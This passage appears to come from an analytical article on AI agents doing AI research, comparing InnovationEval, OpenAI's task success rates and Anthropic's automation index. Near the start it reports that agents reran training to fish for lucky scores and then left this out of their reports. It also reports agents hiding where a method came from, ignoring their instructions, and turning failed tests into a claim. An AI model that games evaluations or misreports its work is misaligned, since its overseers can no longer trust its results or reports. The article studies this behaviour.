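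Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both Fable 5 and Sol repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Epoch AI disqualified the gains from these reruns. In its report, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms were based on.

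Sol behaved differently in its shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by Opus 4.8 either. The scaffolds and instructions differed, but one likely reason is that a lucky run could raise the score in InnovationEval, while the shadow evaluation had no such score.

Epoch AI also tested models that already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but dropped it after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when it could read the paper. A lack of good ideas therefore can't fully explain why the models fall short. Fable 5.1's run is also clearer evidence than the shadow evaluations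 that giving up early hurts results, because the idea it abandoned was known to work.

InnovationEval has so far covered only one innovation, SDPO, which was successful. Most ideas for training methods fail, so a human team given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting point might well have found nothing as good. Without such a team for comparison, the 15% share measures the agents only against one published success, not against an ordinary researcher. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic can do internally, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason.

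### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

AI companies can observe far more research than any outside test covers, because their staff give agents work all day. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

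An AI agent measures success by inspecting records of what researchers asked for and what happened. It sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and decides whether each succeeded. The September results leave out tasks whose outcome the agent could not determine, which probably include many open-ended ones. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

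A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives estimates for work that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two to those in OpenAI's summary:

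| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A company that wanted to teach research taste by RL would need many new training environments. At the 29% rate, people would still have to do or repair most of the work of building them.

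OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% (0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25%) to 47%, even if the agents' abilities stayed the same. A change in tasks could also lower the rate, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

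The November report also covers who had the main ideas behind recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The staff responsible for later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

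These are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions best, but these accounts fit the September finding that high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents still lack research taste, although one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Researchers still value the agents highly. In one small survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

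### Anthropic's index, and why the figures don't compare

Anthropic publishes a different kind of measure, its R&D Automation Index. According to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own work.

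Because the index uses a threshold, it can also rise very quickly when the models improve only a little. If Claude had been close to leading a large share of the work in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of that work past the threshold by August.

| Measure | What the figure is a share of | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Papers on open research questions | The original papers' authors | 0 of 2 accepted |
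| InnovationEval | The improvement that SDPO achieved | Epoch AI, from measured scores | 15%, or 35% on a generous reading |
| OpenAI's success rate | Tasks of two to four hours that staff gave to agents | An AI classifier | 46% |
| Anthropic's index | Anthropic's AI research and development | Claude models | 26% |

OpenAI's 46% covers only work that someone chose to give an agent, whereas Anthropic's 26% is a share of the company's AI research. If OpenAI's researchers delegated a third of their work and the agents finished 46% of that, the agents would have completed about 15% of the total. Leading a piece of work is also different from finishing it successfully. So the figures do not show that OpenAI's agents are ahead of Anthropic's.

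An agent can succeed on short tasks and still fail at whole projects. Suppose a project requires five consecutive tasks of two to four hours, and the agent has an independent 46% chance of succeeding at each. If nobody corrects it, it completes all five about 2% of the time. Its real chances should be better because it can retry a failed task, but only if it notices the failure. At OpenAI, a researcher can notice failures that the agent misses, and the agents start with a task that a person thought worth doing.

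Automating a large share of the work need not make research much faster. In the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the shadow evaluators argue that the slowest parts would then set the pace. If agents made half of the work 100 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 50.5% as long, so research would go slightly less than twice as fast. They add that parts of AI research with a clear score, such as making models cheaper to run, may still speed up a great deal.

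### Missing training signals

The results of the shadow evaluations look like what one would expect from models that practised mainly on work a program can check. The agents could repair a crashed machine, where success is easy to check. But they misjudged when six failed tests were enough, a decision for which a company has no ready score.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation less well. Agents did worst at writing code for running models, even though tests can check much of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If only ease of checking mattered, the order should be closer to the reverse. Code for running models may be harder to write, or the classifier may accept a plausible summary more readily than a program that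 has to run. A task's difficulty and the strictness of its grading affect the success rate along with the training.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an attempt by the London company Inherent to supply a reward signal for research. Inherent made 310 tasks from 100 published papers, removing one graph of results for each task. Its agent, Faraday, has to reproduce the missing graph by running real experiments. Faraday plans the work and gives the coding to Codex. A judge model that can see the original graph then scores each attempt against a rubric written for that task.

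Inc. Russia reports the company's claim that Faraday, built on a model with 27 billion weights, scored higher on these tasks than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is some evidence that rubric rewards can teach a model to direct experiments, but the same company built the training tasks and the test. The tasks also always have a known result to aim for. The agent with the table networks had no such result, and it needed a way to tell whether its idea was bad or its test was too small.

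Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide a reward for open-ended work, because the agents' reviewer rejected every draft. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The agents' reviewer also mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright, and it listed the papers' worst faults among many minor ones.

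### Other causes of failure

A reader of the essay objected that the study tests the scaffold as much as the model. Keeping to a long-term goal, dividing up a budget and deciding when to stop exploring all depend partly on the software around the model. Two-thirds of the collaborators in the survey had also said that a poor scaffold might explain a failure. OpenClaw, the scaffold used in the study, had an unresolved bug that forced 14 restarts in the run on table networks and five in the other run, and the agent lost some of its working context at each restart.

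However, the run with more restarts did not fail differently, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of the mistakes in another scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign OpenClaw's instructions after their trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and these did not solve the main problems. So a simple fault in OpenClaw probably does not explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues tried only two scaffolds, though, and spent less effort on the second, so a much better one could still help.

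The instructions may have pushed the agents towards weak papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may be why the agent with the table networks turned its failed tests into a claim. But the instructions also told the agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged sooner that they had done enough. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration and later ignored them.

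Limited memory could explain some of this. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long run the scaffold replaces older material with summaries, which may leave out a rule. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and the conference would have rejected them without review for that. A program can count pages, so training could reward models for obeying the limit. The agents may have lost track of it, or their training may have included too few projects long enough for rules to get lost.

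The cause of the unused budgets is less clear. Kirgis and colleagues think that the models have learned from human writing how long work takes and don't allow for their own speed. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it may stop after doing what would have taken a person a week. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu and colleagues had already found that earlier models, including GPT-5, were impatient and used resources poorly. RL could in principle penalise wasted time, but an agent that just kept running experiments would also avoid the penalty. To use the remaining 59% of its budget well, the agent needed to know which experiment was worth the money.

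In trial runs on both questions without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the authors. Extended reasoning gave the later runs better writing and much better surveys of earlier work, but they showed the same failures of judgement. The co-authors disagree about what to call these failures. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see agents that commit to an early conclusion and can't abandon it.

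A researcher could help separate these causes by restarting the run on table networks several times from the point where the agent settled on its approach, which Kirgis and colleagues' logs roughly show. Each restart would change one thing. In the first, the agent would get the full instructions again; in the second, it would get a better scaffold; and in the third, a person would tell it only to "test the best idea properly before you drop it". If repeating the instructions fixed the run, memory would be the likely cause. If only the person's advice did, the agent could carry out the research but couldn't tell that it needed to, and a better training signal would have to teach that kind of judgement.
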